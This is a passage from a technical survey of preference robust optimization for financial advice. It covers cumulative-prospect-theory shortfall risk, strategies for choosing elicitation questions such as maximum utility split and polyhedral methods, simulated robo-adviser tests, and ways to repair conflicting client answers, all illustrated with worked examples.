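where c is the highest tolerable expected value of ℓ. For example, suppose a position has an even chance of losing 100 or nothing. After an injection of m, it leaves either a loss of 100 − m or a surplus of m. If losses weigh λ times as much as surpluses and c = 0, the position is acceptable once λ(100 − m) is no more than m. The required capital is 50 when λ = 1 and 71.4 when λ = 2.5.

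In *Shortfall Risk Models When Information on Loss Function Is Incomplete*, Delage, Guo and Xu (2022) define a robust version that uses the worst loss function in an ambiguity set. If the adviser knows only that λ is between 1 and 2.5, the robust capital is 71.4. Delage, Guo and Xu assume that ℓ is convex, meaning the client is risk-averse, and show that choosing the best position is then a tractable convex problem when there are finitely many scenarios.

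Robust capital is less sensitive to arbitrary choices than worst-case expected utility, and it is measured in money. With c = 0 and ℓ(0) = 0, multiplying ℓ by 100 changes nothing, since only the sign of the expected value matters. Delage and Li (2015), in *Minimizing risk exposure when the choice of a risk measure is ambiguous*, explain a related banking principle, that a position which always pays a fixed amount more than another should need that much less in reserve. They take the worst case over all risk measures that have this property and fit the client's answers. Their model does not need the independence axiom, but it suits only clients whose attitude to a given risk hardly changes with their wealth.

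The opposite simplification makes the loss function a straight line and leaves the weighting function unknown. Wang and Xu did this in 2023 in their preference robust distortion risk measure, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a special case of their own measure. The required capital is then the average loss under distorted probabilities, and the robust version takes the largest such average over the plausible weighting functions. For a 1 per cent chance of losing 100, the average loss without distortion is 1. If the client might give that chance a weight between 3 and 9 per cent, the robust capital is 9.

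### What the weighting adds

Zhang and colleagues compare the models on a position that loses 0.5 with probability 0.33, 0.4 with probability 0.66, and nothing otherwise. Its average loss is 0.429. All the functions are known here, so the differences in the results come from the models alone.

| Model | Loss function | Weighting functions | Required capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | curved | none | 0.4441 |
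| Weighting only | straight | one | 0.4282 |
| Rank-dependent utility | curved | one | 0.4451 |
| CPT | curved | two | 0.4491 |

In every row the capital is between 0.4 and 0.5, so it fully covers every loss except the largest. That loss has a stated probability of 0.33, but CPT gives it a weight of 0.395, and the single weighting function gives it 0.347. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the simpler models are inappropriate for a client who follows CPT. However, the gap between CPT and expected utility is only about 1 per cent of the capital, and the curvature of the loss function matters more than the weighting.

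The gap is much larger for rare losses. With λ = 2 and no curvature, a 1 per cent chance of losing 100 requires capital of 2.0 under the stated probabilities and 8.0 under Tversky and Kahneman's weights.

CPT can also penalise diversification. Suppose there are ten equally likely states of the world and ten positions. Each position loses nothing in one state, a different one for each position, and 100 in the other nine. With λ = 1, no curvature and the same weights, each position needs capital of 80.6, because the client underweights a 90 per cent chance of loss. A portfolio with a tenth of each position is certain to lose 90, so it needs capital of 90. Delage and Li rule this out by assuming that diversification never increases risk. Zhang and colleagues accept it because the conditions that would prevent it conflict with the shapes that experiments usually find.

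### One set for three functions

In the model of Zhang and colleagues, the ambiguity set contains every triple (u, g₋, g₊) that has the assumed shapes and fits the client's answers. The adviser can't build a separate set for each function, because an answer usually restricts two or three of them together. Suppose u(100) = 1 and the client prefers a sure 45 to an even chance of 100. This means that

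$$u(45)\ \ge\ g_+(0.5)$$

The client may value 45 highly or may underweight an even chance. If g₊(0.5) is 0.42, u(45) can be 0.45, so the client's utility function need not be concave. An adviser who assumes expected utility would conclude that u(45) is at least 0.5 and exclude this client's utility function.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a simulated client prefers a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of gaining 0.25 and a 60 per cent chance of losing 0.15 over a sure gain of 0.01. Under the client's true utility function and the stated probabilities, the sure gain is better. An adviser who ignores probability weighting would therefore rule out the true function after this one truthful answer.

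Robust capital is the largest amount that any triple requires. Zhang and colleagues prove that it is also the smallest amount that makes the position acceptable under every triple. To test a given amount of cash, the adviser therefore needs to find the triple that makes the position look worst.

This search involves only a finite list of numbers. For a given amount of cash, the position's value depends on u only at the scenario payoffs, and on the weighting functions only at the scenarios' cumulative probabilities. The answers depend on u and the weighting functions only at the amounts and probabilities in the questions. The adviser can mark all these points, along with the points where the curves turn, and join them with straight lines. The new functions keep the same shapes and give the same values and answers, so at least one worst case is piecewise linear.

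CPT multiplies the utility of each payoff by its weight, and both are now unknown, just as when the probabilities themselves were ambiguous. This makes the problem bilinear, and it may have many separate peaks. Even after Zhang and colleagues removed the products from the constraints, a commercial solver took about 1,946 seconds (32 minutes) to test a single amount of cash with 10 scenarios and 50 answers.

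### Questions that avoid the products

They remove those products by asking four types of question, each comparing a gamble with a sure amount.

| Type | Gamble | Sure amount | What the answer restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the worst loss or nothing | a loss | u for losses and g₋ |
| 2 | the best gain or nothing | a gain | u for gains and g₊ |
| 3 | the worst loss or the best gain | nothing | the ratio of their utilities |
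| 4 | any loss or any gain | an amount between them | u as a whole |

In types 1 and 2, the gamble's only outcome other than 0 is at one end of the range, where the adviser can fix the utility at −1 or 1. The product of weight and utility is then just the weight or its negative. The choice between a sure 45 and an even chance of 100 is of type 2, so the answer gives a linear constraint on u(45) and g₊(0.5).

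These questions scale gains and losses separately, so they can't show how the two compare. Type 3 questions provide the ratio between them. The adviser varies the probability of the best gain until the client finds the gamble as good as getting nothing, halving the remaining range with each answer. In one simulation, ten questions gave a ratio of 1.0185, and the true value was 1.0226.

Types 3 and 4 mix gains with losses, so the products would appear in the constraints again. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by estimating the weighting functions from the first two types and then treating the weights as known. This makes the constraints linear but weakens the guarantee, because if the estimated weights are wrong, a truthful answer can exclude the client's real utility function.

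To choose the questions, they extend a polyhedral method that a later section describes for expected utility. They treat each function's increments between breakpoints as coordinates, so the possible functions form a region with flat sides. They then find the region's analytic centre and the direction in which the region is longest. The next question offers two options that are equally good for the functions at the centre, so the answer cuts the region through its centre. They use the two ends of the longest axis to choose the amount and the probability in the question.

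In a small example, outcomes run from 0 to 0.5, and the simulated utility function has a single inner breakpoint at 0.25. The client prefers a sure 0.25 to a 60 per cent chance of 0.5, but prefers that gamble to a sure 0.1355. The next question raises the sure amount to about 0.195, and the client takes it. This answer is correct for the client's smooth curve, which gives 0.195 a utility of 0.57, compared with a weight of 0.56 for the gamble. But a straight line from 0 to the curve's height at 0.25 gives 0.195 a utility of 0.53, which is below the gamble's 0.56, so the answer removes the best straight-line approximation from the region. Zhang and colleagues call this a direction error. Adding each new amount to the breakpoints fixes it, but makes the program larger with every question.

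### Bisection and the McCormick relaxation

The adviser can find the robust capital by bisection, because more cash never makes a position less acceptable, whatever the three functions are. The test of each amount still has products of unknowns in its objective. Zhang and colleagues approximate these with a McCormick relaxation, which replaces each product with a new unknown and puts linear limits on it.

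Suppose a utility rise a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and a weight b is between 0.3 and 0.5. The program replaces ab with w and requires

$$w\ge 0.3a+0.4b-0.12,\qquad w\ge 0.5a+0.6b-0.30$$
$$w\le 0.3a+0.6b-0.18,\qquad w\le 0.5a+0.4b-0.20$$

Each limit comes from multiplying two differences whose signs are known. For example, (a − 0.4)(b − 0.3) cannot be negative, and expanding it gives the first limit. At a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, the true product is 0.2, and the four limits allow any w from 0.19 to 0.21.

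The piecewise version splits the range of b into segments and uses a yes-or-no variable to record which segment b is in. Two segments halve the largest error, from 0.01 to 0.005. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, like the one for John's portfolio. A test with 10 scenarios takes about 10 seconds with one segment, 30 seconds with ten and two minutes with twenty.

Relaxing the products can only make the worst case look worse, so the computed capital may be too high for the given set but is never too low.

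### The numerical tests

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated client with an S-shaped utility function and inverse S-shaped weighting functions, both with γ = 0.6. The position had ten equally likely losses between 0 and 0.5. They asked 10 to 50 questions of each of three types (1, 2 and 4). As the number of questions rose, the range of possible utility functions narrowed around the true one.

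They then checked whether the worst-case functions could predict the client's choices in 100 new random questions, and repeated the simulation 20 times for each number of queries. With 50 questions of each type and the weighting functions fixed at their central estimates, about 98 per cent of the predictions were right. Using the McCormick relaxation with two or five segments made little difference. They also drew 20 random samples each of 10, 30 and 100 losses, and the estimated capital appeared to converge as the samples grew.

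The hit rate is impressive, but reaching it takes about 160 questions, including ten of type 3, and the simulated client answers them all correctly. Many random choices are also easy to predict because one option is often far better. Even with perfect answers, Zhang and colleagues had to impose the shape conditions at only some of the breakpoints to ensure the program had a solution.

The capital figures are harder to interpret. With the true functions, the position needs 0.2044 in capital, although its losses are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and so average 0.25. This happens because the test uses the same function in the questions, where negative amounts are losses, and in the shortfall formula, where they are surplus cash. The function is steeper for negative amounts, which makes the client loss-averse in the questions but gives extra weight to surpluses when the program computes the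 capital. This doesn't affect the hit rates, but it makes the example a poor guide to how much capital a loss-averse client would need.

Two further comparisons support modelling the weights. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same client's answers to a method that assumes expected utility, the true utility function was outside the set after 40 questions, and the robust capital was too high after 50. They also fitted standard parametric curves to the elicited functions. These curves did about as well for the weights but worse for the utility function, where they fitted a power curve and the true function was exponential. The parametric fit might have done better for a client whose true utility function was a power curve.

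All these tests evaluate a given position. Zhang and colleagues formulate the problem of choosing the best portfolio under CPT, but bisection on the capital alone cannot solve it, because the portfolio must be chosen as well.

### Should advice follow distorted probabilities?

Armbruster and Delage deliberately leave probability weighting out of their model, while Zhang and colleagues include it, although they call expected utility a normative benchmark. These choices are compatible if one model is for advising people and the other is for describing them, but an adviser who relies on a client's answers has to describe the client as well as advise them.

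Suppose a client has a linear utility function and Tversky and Kahneman's probability weights, and finds a sure 42 as good as an even chance of 100. One adviser follows the client's weights. A second uses the client's answers to separate the weights from the utility function, then applies that function to the stated probabilities. A third ignores weighting, concludes that u(42) = 0.5 and treats the client as risk-averse.

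| Choice | Follow the weights | Correct them | Ignore them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 45 or an even chance of 100 | sure 45 | gamble | sure 45 |
| Sure 3 or a 1% chance of 100 | gamble | sure 3 | sure 3 |

The third adviser agrees with the first about the even chance and with the second about the small chance, so the third adviser's advice follows neither principle. It may be right to leave probability weights out of the objective, but ignoring them when interpreting the person's answers builds the person's distortion of probabilities into the utility function.

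Correcting the weights is also easier to compute. The adviser still needs the joint set to interpret the answers, but the objective multiplies each unknown utility by a known probability instead of an unknown weight. The adviser can also make the answers easier to interpret by asking mainly about one-in-three chances of a gain and varying the prizes. Such a chance gets a weight between 32 and 36 per cent at all five estimates in the table of weights, so the adviser can learn about u for gains with little interference from g₊.

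The case for correcting a client's answers is strongest when the client has made a mistake about the odds. The client above would pay up to 5.50 for a 1 per cent chance of 100. A hundred such tickets would cost 550 and win 100 on average, and a client who sees this calculation may well withdraw the answer. Weighted preferences also violate the independence axiom, as in the Allais paradox (discussed in a later section). Delage and Li suggest that advisers could identify and perhaps correct answers affected by cognitive biases.

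Some clients will understand the calculation and keep their answer. A homeowner may know that a fire has a 1 per cent chance and still want to pay several times the average loss to be rid of the worry. Utility curvature can justify part of that premium. If the homeowner stands by the rest, the weight they give the fire expresses an attitude to risk, not a false belief about the odds, and replacing it with 1 per cent would substitute the adviser's attitude for theirs. An adviser can't tell from choices alone whether a client holds this attitude or has made a mistake, because both kinds of client give the same answers until someone shows them the arithmetic. It therefore makes sense to compute one recommendation with the client's weights and another with the stated probabilities, and to go back to the client only when they differ.

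## Which questions narrow the set fastest?

In the simulations published so far, the ambiguity set shrinks fastest when the adviser always asks about the sum of money whose utility is least certain. Chen and colleagues proposed this strategy in 2026 and call it maximum utility split. It shrinks the set much faster than older strategies, but the simulated clients never make a mistake. The question that shrinks the set most also does not always help the decision most.

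### The standard query

Most strategies use the same form of question. The client chooses between a sure sum r₂ and a gamble that pays r₃ with probability p and r₁ otherwise, with r₂ between r₁ and r₃. The client finds the sure sum at least as good when

$$u(r_2)\ \ge\ (1-p)\,u(r_1)+p\,u(r_3)$$

If r₁ is the worst outcome and r₃ the best, this reduces to u(r₂) ≥ p, as in the earlier choice between a sure 50 and a 60 per cent chance of 100.

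Choosing p is easy once the adviser has chosen r₂. If p lies outside the range of values that u(r₂) can still take, the adviser can already predict the answer. If p is in the middle of that range, either answer halves it. Ten such questions about one sum reduce the range of its utility by a factor of about 1,000. But the client has a utility for every sum, and the strategies differ mainly in which sum the adviser asks about next.

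### Random questions

In random utility split, one of the strategies that Armbruster and Delage tested, the adviser picks r₂ at random between the worst and best outcomes. The adviser then uses linear programs to find the lowest and highest values of u(r₂) in the set, and puts p halfway between them.

Suppose outcomes run from 0 to 100, the client is risk-averse, and the slope of u is at most 0.1, ten times its average. Before any answers, u(x) is at least x/100 and at most the smaller of 0.1x and 1. The area between these bounds is 45. If the random draw is 70, the utility of 70 lies between 0.7 and 1, so p is the midpoint, 0.85. A client who takes the sure 70 reduces the area to 37.5. If the draw is 10, the range is 0.1 to 1 and p is 0.55. A client who takes the sure 10 reduces the area to 22.5. Chen and colleagues use these two questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, to show how much less a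 poor draw can narrow the set.

Random relative utility split draws r₁ and r₃ at random as well, and sets r₂ halfway between them. The answer then restricts a ratio:

$$\frac{u(r_2)-u(r_1)}{u(r_3)-u(r_1)}\ \ge\ p\quad\text{or}\quad \le\ p$$

For a risk-averse client this ratio is between ½ and 1, so an early question might test the midpoint by offering a choice between a sure 60 and a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of 80 and a 25 per cent chance of 40. Answers to such questions show how sharply the curve bends between two sums, but not how high it is there.

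### Questions chosen for the decision

Armbruster and Delage's third strategy is objective-driven. It scores each question by how much the answer would improve the best worst-case value, regardless of the size of the set.

Suppose the client must choose between a sure 45 and an even chance of 100. The gamble has the best worst-case value, 0.5. If the client takes the sure 10 in the question above, u(45) is at least 0.725, so the best worst-case value rises to 0.725. If the client takes the sure 70, it rises only to 0.546. The opposite answers leave it at 0.5. An objective-driven adviser would therefore ask about 10 rather than 70. If every option paid either 0 or 100, its expected utility would be its chance of paying 100, and no answer could change the advice, but an adviser using one of the other strategies would keep asking questions.

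In Armbruster and Delage's simulation, four objective-driven questions raised the average weekly certainty equivalent by 0.2 percentage points, about half of the 0.4 points available. A short interview can therefore be worthwhile even if it leaves most of the utility curve undetermined. But the questions are chosen for one decision, so an adviser who later faces different options may have learned little about the sums that now matter.

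### Maximum utility split, by hand

Maximum utility split keeps r₁ and r₃ at the two extremes and asks about the sum with the widest range:

$$r_2=\arg\max_{x}\Big[\max_{u\in U}u(x)-\min_{u\in U}u(x)\Big],\qquad p=\tfrac12\Big[\max_{u\in U}u(r_2)+\min_{u\in U}u(r_2)\Big]$$

This example uses the same starting set and a client whose true function is (1 − e^(−0.06x))/(1 − e^(−6)), the function Chen and colleagues use in their main test.

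In round one, the range is widest at 10, where it runs from 0.1 to 1, so the adviser offers a choice between a sure 10 and a 55 per cent chance of 100. The client's utility for 10 is 0.45, so the client takes the gamble, and the adviser learns that u(10) is at most 0.55.

For round two, the adviser redraws the bounds. The lower bound stays at x/100, because a straight-line utility function still fits the client's first answer. Above 10, a concave curve cannot rise above the line from 0 through 0.55 at 10, so u(x) is at most 0.055x until that line reaches 1 at 18.2. The range of possible utilities is now widest at 18.2, where it runs from 0.18 to 1. The adviser offers a choice between a sure 18.2 and a 59 per cent chance of 100. The client's utility for 18.2 is 0.67, so the client takes the sure sum. The lower bound then rises from 0 to 0.59 at 18.2 and on to 1 at 100, and this raises the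 lowest possible utility of 10 from 0.1 to 0.325.

| | Question | Answer | Widest range left | Area between bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.90, at 10 | 45.0 |
| Round 1 | sure 10 or 55% chance of 100 | gamble | 0.82, at 18.2 | 42.1 |
| Round 2 | sure 18.2 or 59% chance of 100 | sure sum | 0.41, at 18.2 | 21.6 |

The first answer halved the range at 10 but hardly changed the set as a whole, since a curve can pass below 0.55 at 10 and still reach 1 soon afterwards. The opposite answer would have cut the area to 22.5. The method splits the range evenly at one sum, but one answer can rule out much more than the other elsewhere. The third question would again be about 18.2, but now against an 80 per cent chance of 100.

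Finding the widest range takes some work because the upper bound need not be concave. After round one, for example, it bends upwards at 10. Chen and colleagues prove that between any two neighbouring sums from earlier questions, the lower bound is a straight line and the upper bound has at most two straight pieces. The widest range is therefore at one of those sums or at a corner of the upper bound. After 20 answers, the adviser can find all these points by solving at most 120 small linear programs.

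### Cutting a polyhedron

The modified polyhedral method uses the flat-sided region from the last section, where each point stands for a utility function, and cuts off part of it with every answer. Marketing researchers developed the original method to learn how much customers value the features of a product. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* adapts it to curved utility functions in these steps:

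1. Find the region's analytic centre and the direction in which an ellipsoid fitted around that centre is longest.
2. Follow that direction both ways to the edge of the region. The two end points are functions that fit every answer so far but differ strongly.
3. Choose a level D. Among sure sums worth at most D at the centre, pick the best one under the first end function. Among gambles worth at most D at the centre, pick the best one under the second.
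4. Repeat for several values of D, and keep the pair whose cut is closest to perpendicular to the long direction.
5. Ask the question, add its amounts to the breakpoints, and cut the region.

In the paper's example, outcomes can be rescaled to run from −50 to 50. Breakpoints at about −48 and at 0 divide each function into three increments that add up to 1. At the centre each increment is ⅓, and the two end functions have increments (⅔, 0, ⅓) and (0, ⅔, ⅓). With D = 0.4, the question is a choice between a sure loss of 38.4 and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of 0 and a 40 per cent chance of losing 50. Both options are worth 0.4 at the centre, so the cut passes through it. The cut is perpendicular to the line between the two end functions and separates functions whose first increment is larger from those whose second is larger.

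The simulated client is strongly risk-averse and takes the sure loss, so the method keeps only functions with a larger first increment. But the client's true increments are 0.18, 0.81 and 0.01, so a single truthful answer has ruled them out. This is the direction error from the last section. Step 5 prevents it by making −38.4 a breakpoint before the cut.

In *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) choose the cuts first and then construct questions that produce them. Each round makes one cut per dimension of the region. The cuts are perpendicular to one another and placed with reference to the centre of the smallest ball that contains the region. This prevents successive cuts from being nearly parallel, which can happen in the older method and leaves the region long and thin.

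Each increment adds to a lottery's expected utility in proportion to the chance of ending above it, so an adviser can turn a cut into a question. For example, a choice between the second breakpoint for certain and an even chance of the first or third shows which of the first two increments is larger. The lotteries use only existing breakpoints, so a direction error cannot occur. The method adds breakpoints between rounds. However, a cut that involves many increments needs lotteries with many outcomes, which people find harder to compare than a sure sum and a simple gamble.

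### What the proofs guarantee

Chen and colleagues prove that maximum utility split shrinks the set to the client's true function. They assume that the client maximises expected utility and answers every question correctly, and that the function is increasing, concave, no steeper than a known limit and unchanged during the interview.

After enough questions, two must concern nearby sums. The first of these halved the range at its sum, and the slope limit keeps the range at the second sum from being much wider than this half. The method always asks where the range is widest, so when it asks the second question, no sum has a range much wider than the halved one. Repeating the argument shows that the widest range shrinks to zero.

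The theorem guarantees only slow convergence. With a slope limit of ten times the average, it takes about 4,400 questions to guarantee that every remaining function is within 0.1 of the true one. With a limit of twice the average, it takes about 890. The method does far better in simulations, so the theorem is a reason to trust that the method closes in on the true function, but it is little help in deciding how long an interview should be.

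Chen and colleagues know of no such theorem for the two random strategies or for the modified polyhedral method. A version of their argument appears to work for random utility split, because random sums eventually fall close to every sum and each question halves the range at the sum it uses. If so, the two methods differ in practice in speed.

Wei and colleagues prove that their region's diameter shrinks by at least a fixed factor per round when the function is piecewise linear. For other increasing functions with limited slope, they bound the error by the sum of the error from the remaining region and the error from drawing straight lines between breakpoints. They do not need concavity, but they too assume error-free answers. Geometry may explain why the guarantee weakens as the number of breakpoints grows. In two dimensions, two perpendicular cuts through the centre of a disc leave a quarter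 of it, which fits in a disc with 71 per cent of the radius. In ten dimensions, ten such cuts through a ball leave a piece that may need a ball with 95 per cent of the radius, so it takes 14 rounds, or 140 questions, to be sure of halving the radius.

| Strategy | Next question | Assumed about u | Convergence theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random utility split | a random sum | increasing; often concave | none known |
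| Random relative utility split | the midpoint of two random sums | increasing; often concave | none known |
| Objective-driven | the most useful for the decision | increasing; often concave | not its aim |
| Modified polyhedral | a cut through the centre, across the longest direction | increasing | none known |
| Maximum utility split | the sum with the widest range | increasing, concave, limited slope | yes |
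| Coordinate-wise polyhedral | a set of perpendicular cuts | increasing, limited slope | yes |

### Tests on simulated clients

Chen and colleagues compared four strategies over 50 questions, using the client from the worked example. They measured the area and the largest vertical gap between the smallest and largest functions left in the set. Maximum utility split reduced both fastest, and random utility split did better than its relative version. The polyhedral method converged much faster when it started with one inner breakpoint at 10 than with two at 25 and 75.

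The slowest methods failed because their early questions did not exclude the largest function in the starting set. This function rises to 1 at 10 and is flat after that. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are all above 10, it gives both options a utility of 1, so neither answer can exclude it. Maximum utility split never generates such a question, but the first 21 relative questions all left the function in place, as did the first 31 polyhedral questions with breakpoints at 25 and 75.

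Better questions take longer to compute. These are the total times on a desktop computer, in seconds.

| Questions | Maximum split | Random split | Random relative split | Polyhedral (25 and 75) | Polyhedral (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 18 | 16 |
| 20 | 24 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 105 | 80 |
| 40 | 250 | 4.1 | 8.4 | 6,470 | 1,059 |

With maximum utility split, a client would hardly notice the delay in the first ten questions, but the wait averages 11 seconds between the 20th and the 40th.

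The comparison is not a neutral test of the polyhedral method, which is designed for advisers who know neither the shape nor the steepness of the curve, because the true curve was concave and every method was given that information. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* reports that its method, unlike random relative utility split, performs well without knowing the curve's shape. Wei and colleagues report that their method converges about as fast as the standard polyhedral method when customers value product features additively, and that it converges steadily for curved utility functions. An adviser who is confident that the client is risk-averse has good reason to prefer maximum utility split. For an adviser without that confidence, the evidence does not yet clearly favour one method.

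None of the tests by Armbruster and Delage, by Chen and colleagues or of the modified polyhedral method used human respondents. A computer answered from a known utility function. Chapman and colleagues did choose questions adaptively for real people, but they were fitting a few parameters and not narrowing a set. The omission matters because halving a range pushes each later question closer to the point where the client is indifferent, and people find such choices hardest. (The next section deals with wrong answers.)

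### A simulated robo-adviser

A robo-adviser is an automated service that recommends investments. Chen and colleagues built one for the same simulated client, with five funds (energy shares, technology shares, gold, Treasury bonds and the US dollar) and cash. The program used weekly returns from January 2020 to December 2023 and revised the portfolio every four weeks, based on the previous 30 weeks. Each time, it also asked the client one question, which the client answered always, half the time, a quarter of the time or never.

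The benchmark was the best portfolio under the client's true function. The table shows the typical difference in weekly return from that benchmark, in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the paper's mean squared error.

| Answers | Maximum split | Random split | Random relative split | Polyhedral (25 and 75) | Polyhedral (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.42 | 2.42 | 2.42 | 2.42 | 2.42 |
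| 11 | 0.95 | 1.88 | 2.07 | 1.73 | 1.56 |
| 22 | 0.68 | 1.69 | 1.93 | 1.91 | 1.28 |
| 44 | 0.59 | 1.24 | 1.78 | 1.83 | 1.05 |

Eleven answers to maximum-split questions brought the portfolio closer to the benchmark than 44 answers to any other kind.

Part of this lead may come from the choice of scale. The client invests 10,000 and the utility function covers outcomes up to 100,000, so on a scale from 0 to 100 nearly every portfolio outcome is close to 10. With this slope limit, the first question under maximum utility split is about exactly 10, and the second-best method is the one with a breakpoint there. A test with outcomes spread over the whole range would better show how much of the advantage is general.

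The robo-adviser also maximises expected utility under a single nominal function instead of the worst case. The nominal function is halfway between the lowest function in the set and the one with the largest area under it. Chen and colleagues prove that every function in the set differs from the nominal one by less than 1.5 times the area between the lowest function and the largest-area one. This bounds the error in the nominal function, but the client loses PRO's guarantee, and the test does not show how much each strategy would improve a robust recommendation.

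### Questions about losses

Chen and colleagues extend maximum utility split to S-shaped functions on outcomes from −100 to 100 by fixing u(−100) = −1, u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1. The gamble now pays 100 with probability p and loses 100 otherwise. Its expected utility is 2p − 1, so the answer shows whether u(r₂) is above or below 2p − 1. Flipping the loss side of the curve vertically and horizontally makes it concave, so the same linear programs find the bounds on both sides.

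In a test with 70 questions, maximum utility split again narrowed the set faster than the two random strategies. The test did not include the polyhedral method. The convergence theorem covers only concave functions, but its proof relies on the slope limit and on u being increasing, so it probably also holds for non-concave functions.

The normalisation is a more serious limitation. It makes a loss of 100 exactly as bad as a gain of 100 is good. The curve can still be steeper just below 0 than just above it (about 2.2 times as steep in the test function), but loss aversion must disappear at the largest stakes.

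Suppose a client values a gain of x at x and a loss of x at −2x. This client finds a sure 50 as good as the gamble when p is 0.83, so the adviser concludes that u(50) is 0.67 instead of 0.5. For a loss of 50, every question in the method has p below 0.25, so the client always takes the sure loss and the estimate of u(−50) approaches −0.5. The client's answers are all truthful and consistent with the model, but they lead the adviser to conclude that the client is risk-averse over gains and not loss-averse at all. The adviser would then consider an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 90 acceptable, although the client would refuse it.

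The adviser can avoid the mistake by first finding the p at which the client is indifferent between the gamble and nothing. For this client, p is ⅔, so u(−100) is −2. The last section described such questions as part of the method for distorted probabilities.

The method also works if the adviser assumes only that u is increasing and has a limited slope. With outcomes from 0 to 100 and a slope limit of 0.1, the utility of any sum from 10 to 90 could initially be anything from 0 to 1, so the first question could be about any of these sums.

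### Shrinking the set without asking

When the client will answer no more questions, the adviser can still make the advice less conservative by assuming that the true function is close to the centre of the set. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* does this with the budget Γ, which limits how many increments can depart fully from their central values at once.

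Suppose the breakpoints are 0, 25, 50 and 100, and the adviser assumes no particular shape. The client's answers put the first increment between 0.3 and 0.5 and the second between 0.15 and 0.35, with central values of 0.4 and 0.25. The three increments sum to 1. The client can choose a sure 50 or an even chance of 100, and the gamble is worth 0.5 under every function.

| Γ | Lowest utility of a sure 50 | Recommendation |
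|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65 | sure 50 |
| 1 | 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 | sure 50 |
| 2 | 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45 | gamble |

With Γ = 1, the adviser recommends the sure 50 and gives its worst-case value as 0.55. If both of the client's increments are at their lower limits, the sure 50 is worth only 0.45. The client then gets less than the stated minimum and less than the gamble would have given. A truthful answer to another question shrinks the set without this risk, because it removes only utility functions that aren't the client's.

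The budget is reasonable if functions near the centre are more likely, but the analytic centre is not an estimate of likelihood. It maximises the product of the distances to all the listed limits, so it depends on how the adviser writes them down. For an unknown number between 0 and 1, the centre is 0.5. If the adviser lists the lower limit twice, the set stays the same but the centre moves to 0.67. An adviser who has asked several nearly identical questions should therefore remove redundant limits before relying on the centre, and should tell the client the full worst-case value as well as the one Γ produces.

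## What if the answers conflict or the preferences change?

If a client's answers contradict one another, no utility function fits them all, so the ambiguity set is empty. The adviser can treat the conflict as a mistake and loosen the constraints. But the client's tastes may vary from day to day, or the client may not rank lotteries by expected utility. The advice can depend on which explanation the adviser adopts.

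### Finding the contradiction

Suppose outcomes run from 0 to 100, with u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, and the adviser assumes that the client is risk-averse. The client prefers a sure 50 to a 60 per cent chance of 100, and also prefers a 45 per cent chance of 100 to a sure 40. Under the adviser's assumption these answers conflict, although they concern different sums and neither looks odd on its own. The first answer implies that u(50) is at least 0.6. Because a risk-averse client's utility function is concave, u(40) must be at least four fifths of u(50), and so at least 0.48. But the second answer implies that u(40) is at most 0.45.

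A chain of exchanges shows the conflict. The client would swap a sure 40 for a 45 per cent chance of 100. A risk-averse person finds the sure 40 at least as good as an 80 per cent chance of 50. Replacing that 50 with a 60 per cent chance of 100, which the client likes less, gives a 48 per cent chance of 100. So the client prefers a 45 per cent chance of 100 to a 48 per cent chance of 100.

With dozens of answers, the adviser needs a computer to find such chains. Let W_k be the lottery the client preferred in query k and Y_k the other one. The adviser solves

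$$\min_{u,\gamma}\ \sum_k \gamma_k\quad\text{subject to}\quad E[u(W_k)]-E[u(Y_k)]\ \ge\ -\gamma_k,\quad \gamma_k\ge 0$$

over all normalised functions of the assumed shape. This is a linear program, because it needs only the values of u at the amounts in the queries. The number γ_k is the error in answer k, and on this scale an error of 0.01 is worth one percentage point of the chance of winning 100. If the smallest total is 0, some function fits every answer. Here it is 0.03. The dual variables show which answers produce the conflict. They are 0.8 for the answer about 50 and 1 for the answer about 40, and they would be 0 for any answer that plays no part in the chain.

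It is important to run this check first. If the set is empty, the dual program for choosing the best option is unbounded, because the adviser can go round the chain repeatedly and "prove" any guarantee.

The adviser should also solve the program without assuming concavity. An increasing function with u(40) = 0.45 and u(50) = 0.6 fits both answers, so the adviser may have been wrong to assume concavity.

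### Three ways to loosen the constraints

Armbruster and Delage offer three repairs. Wu, Haskell and colleagues (2022) carry these over to a more general model in *Preference robust optimization with quasi-concave choice functions for multi-attribute prospects*.

One repair allows each answer an error γ_k but limits the total:

$$E[u(W_k)]-E[u(Y_k)]\ \ge\ -\gamma_k,\qquad \sum_k\gamma_k\le\Gamma$$

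The ambiguity set then contains every function that fits the answers with a total error of at most Γ. The errors are extra unknowns, so finding the worst case is still a linear program.

In the example, Γ must be at least 0.03. At exactly 0.03, all the remaining utility functions place the whole error in the answer about 40, because error there removes more of the conflict per unit than error in the other answer. A sure 50 then has a worst-case utility of 0.6. Raising Γ to 0.05 also allows for error in the answer about 50, and the worst-case utility falls to 0.55. If the alternative is a 58 per cent chance of 100, this change switches the recommendation from the sure 50 to the gamble. An adviser who uses the smallest workable Γ is therefore deciding, perhaps without noticing, which answer was wrong.

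The error may instead lie in how the client perceives the amounts. If the client could have misjudged each sure sum by up to δ, the two answers imply only that

$$u(50+\delta)\ \ge\ 0.6,\qquad u(40-\delta)\ \le\ 0.45$$

A concave function can satisfy both once δ reaches about 1.43. The adviser chooses δ in advance, so these constraints are linear too. This repair suits a client who rounds amounts or forgets a fee, while an error margin suits one who hesitates when two options are nearly equal. The repair has no total budget, so it weakens every answer as if the client had misjudged all the amounts.

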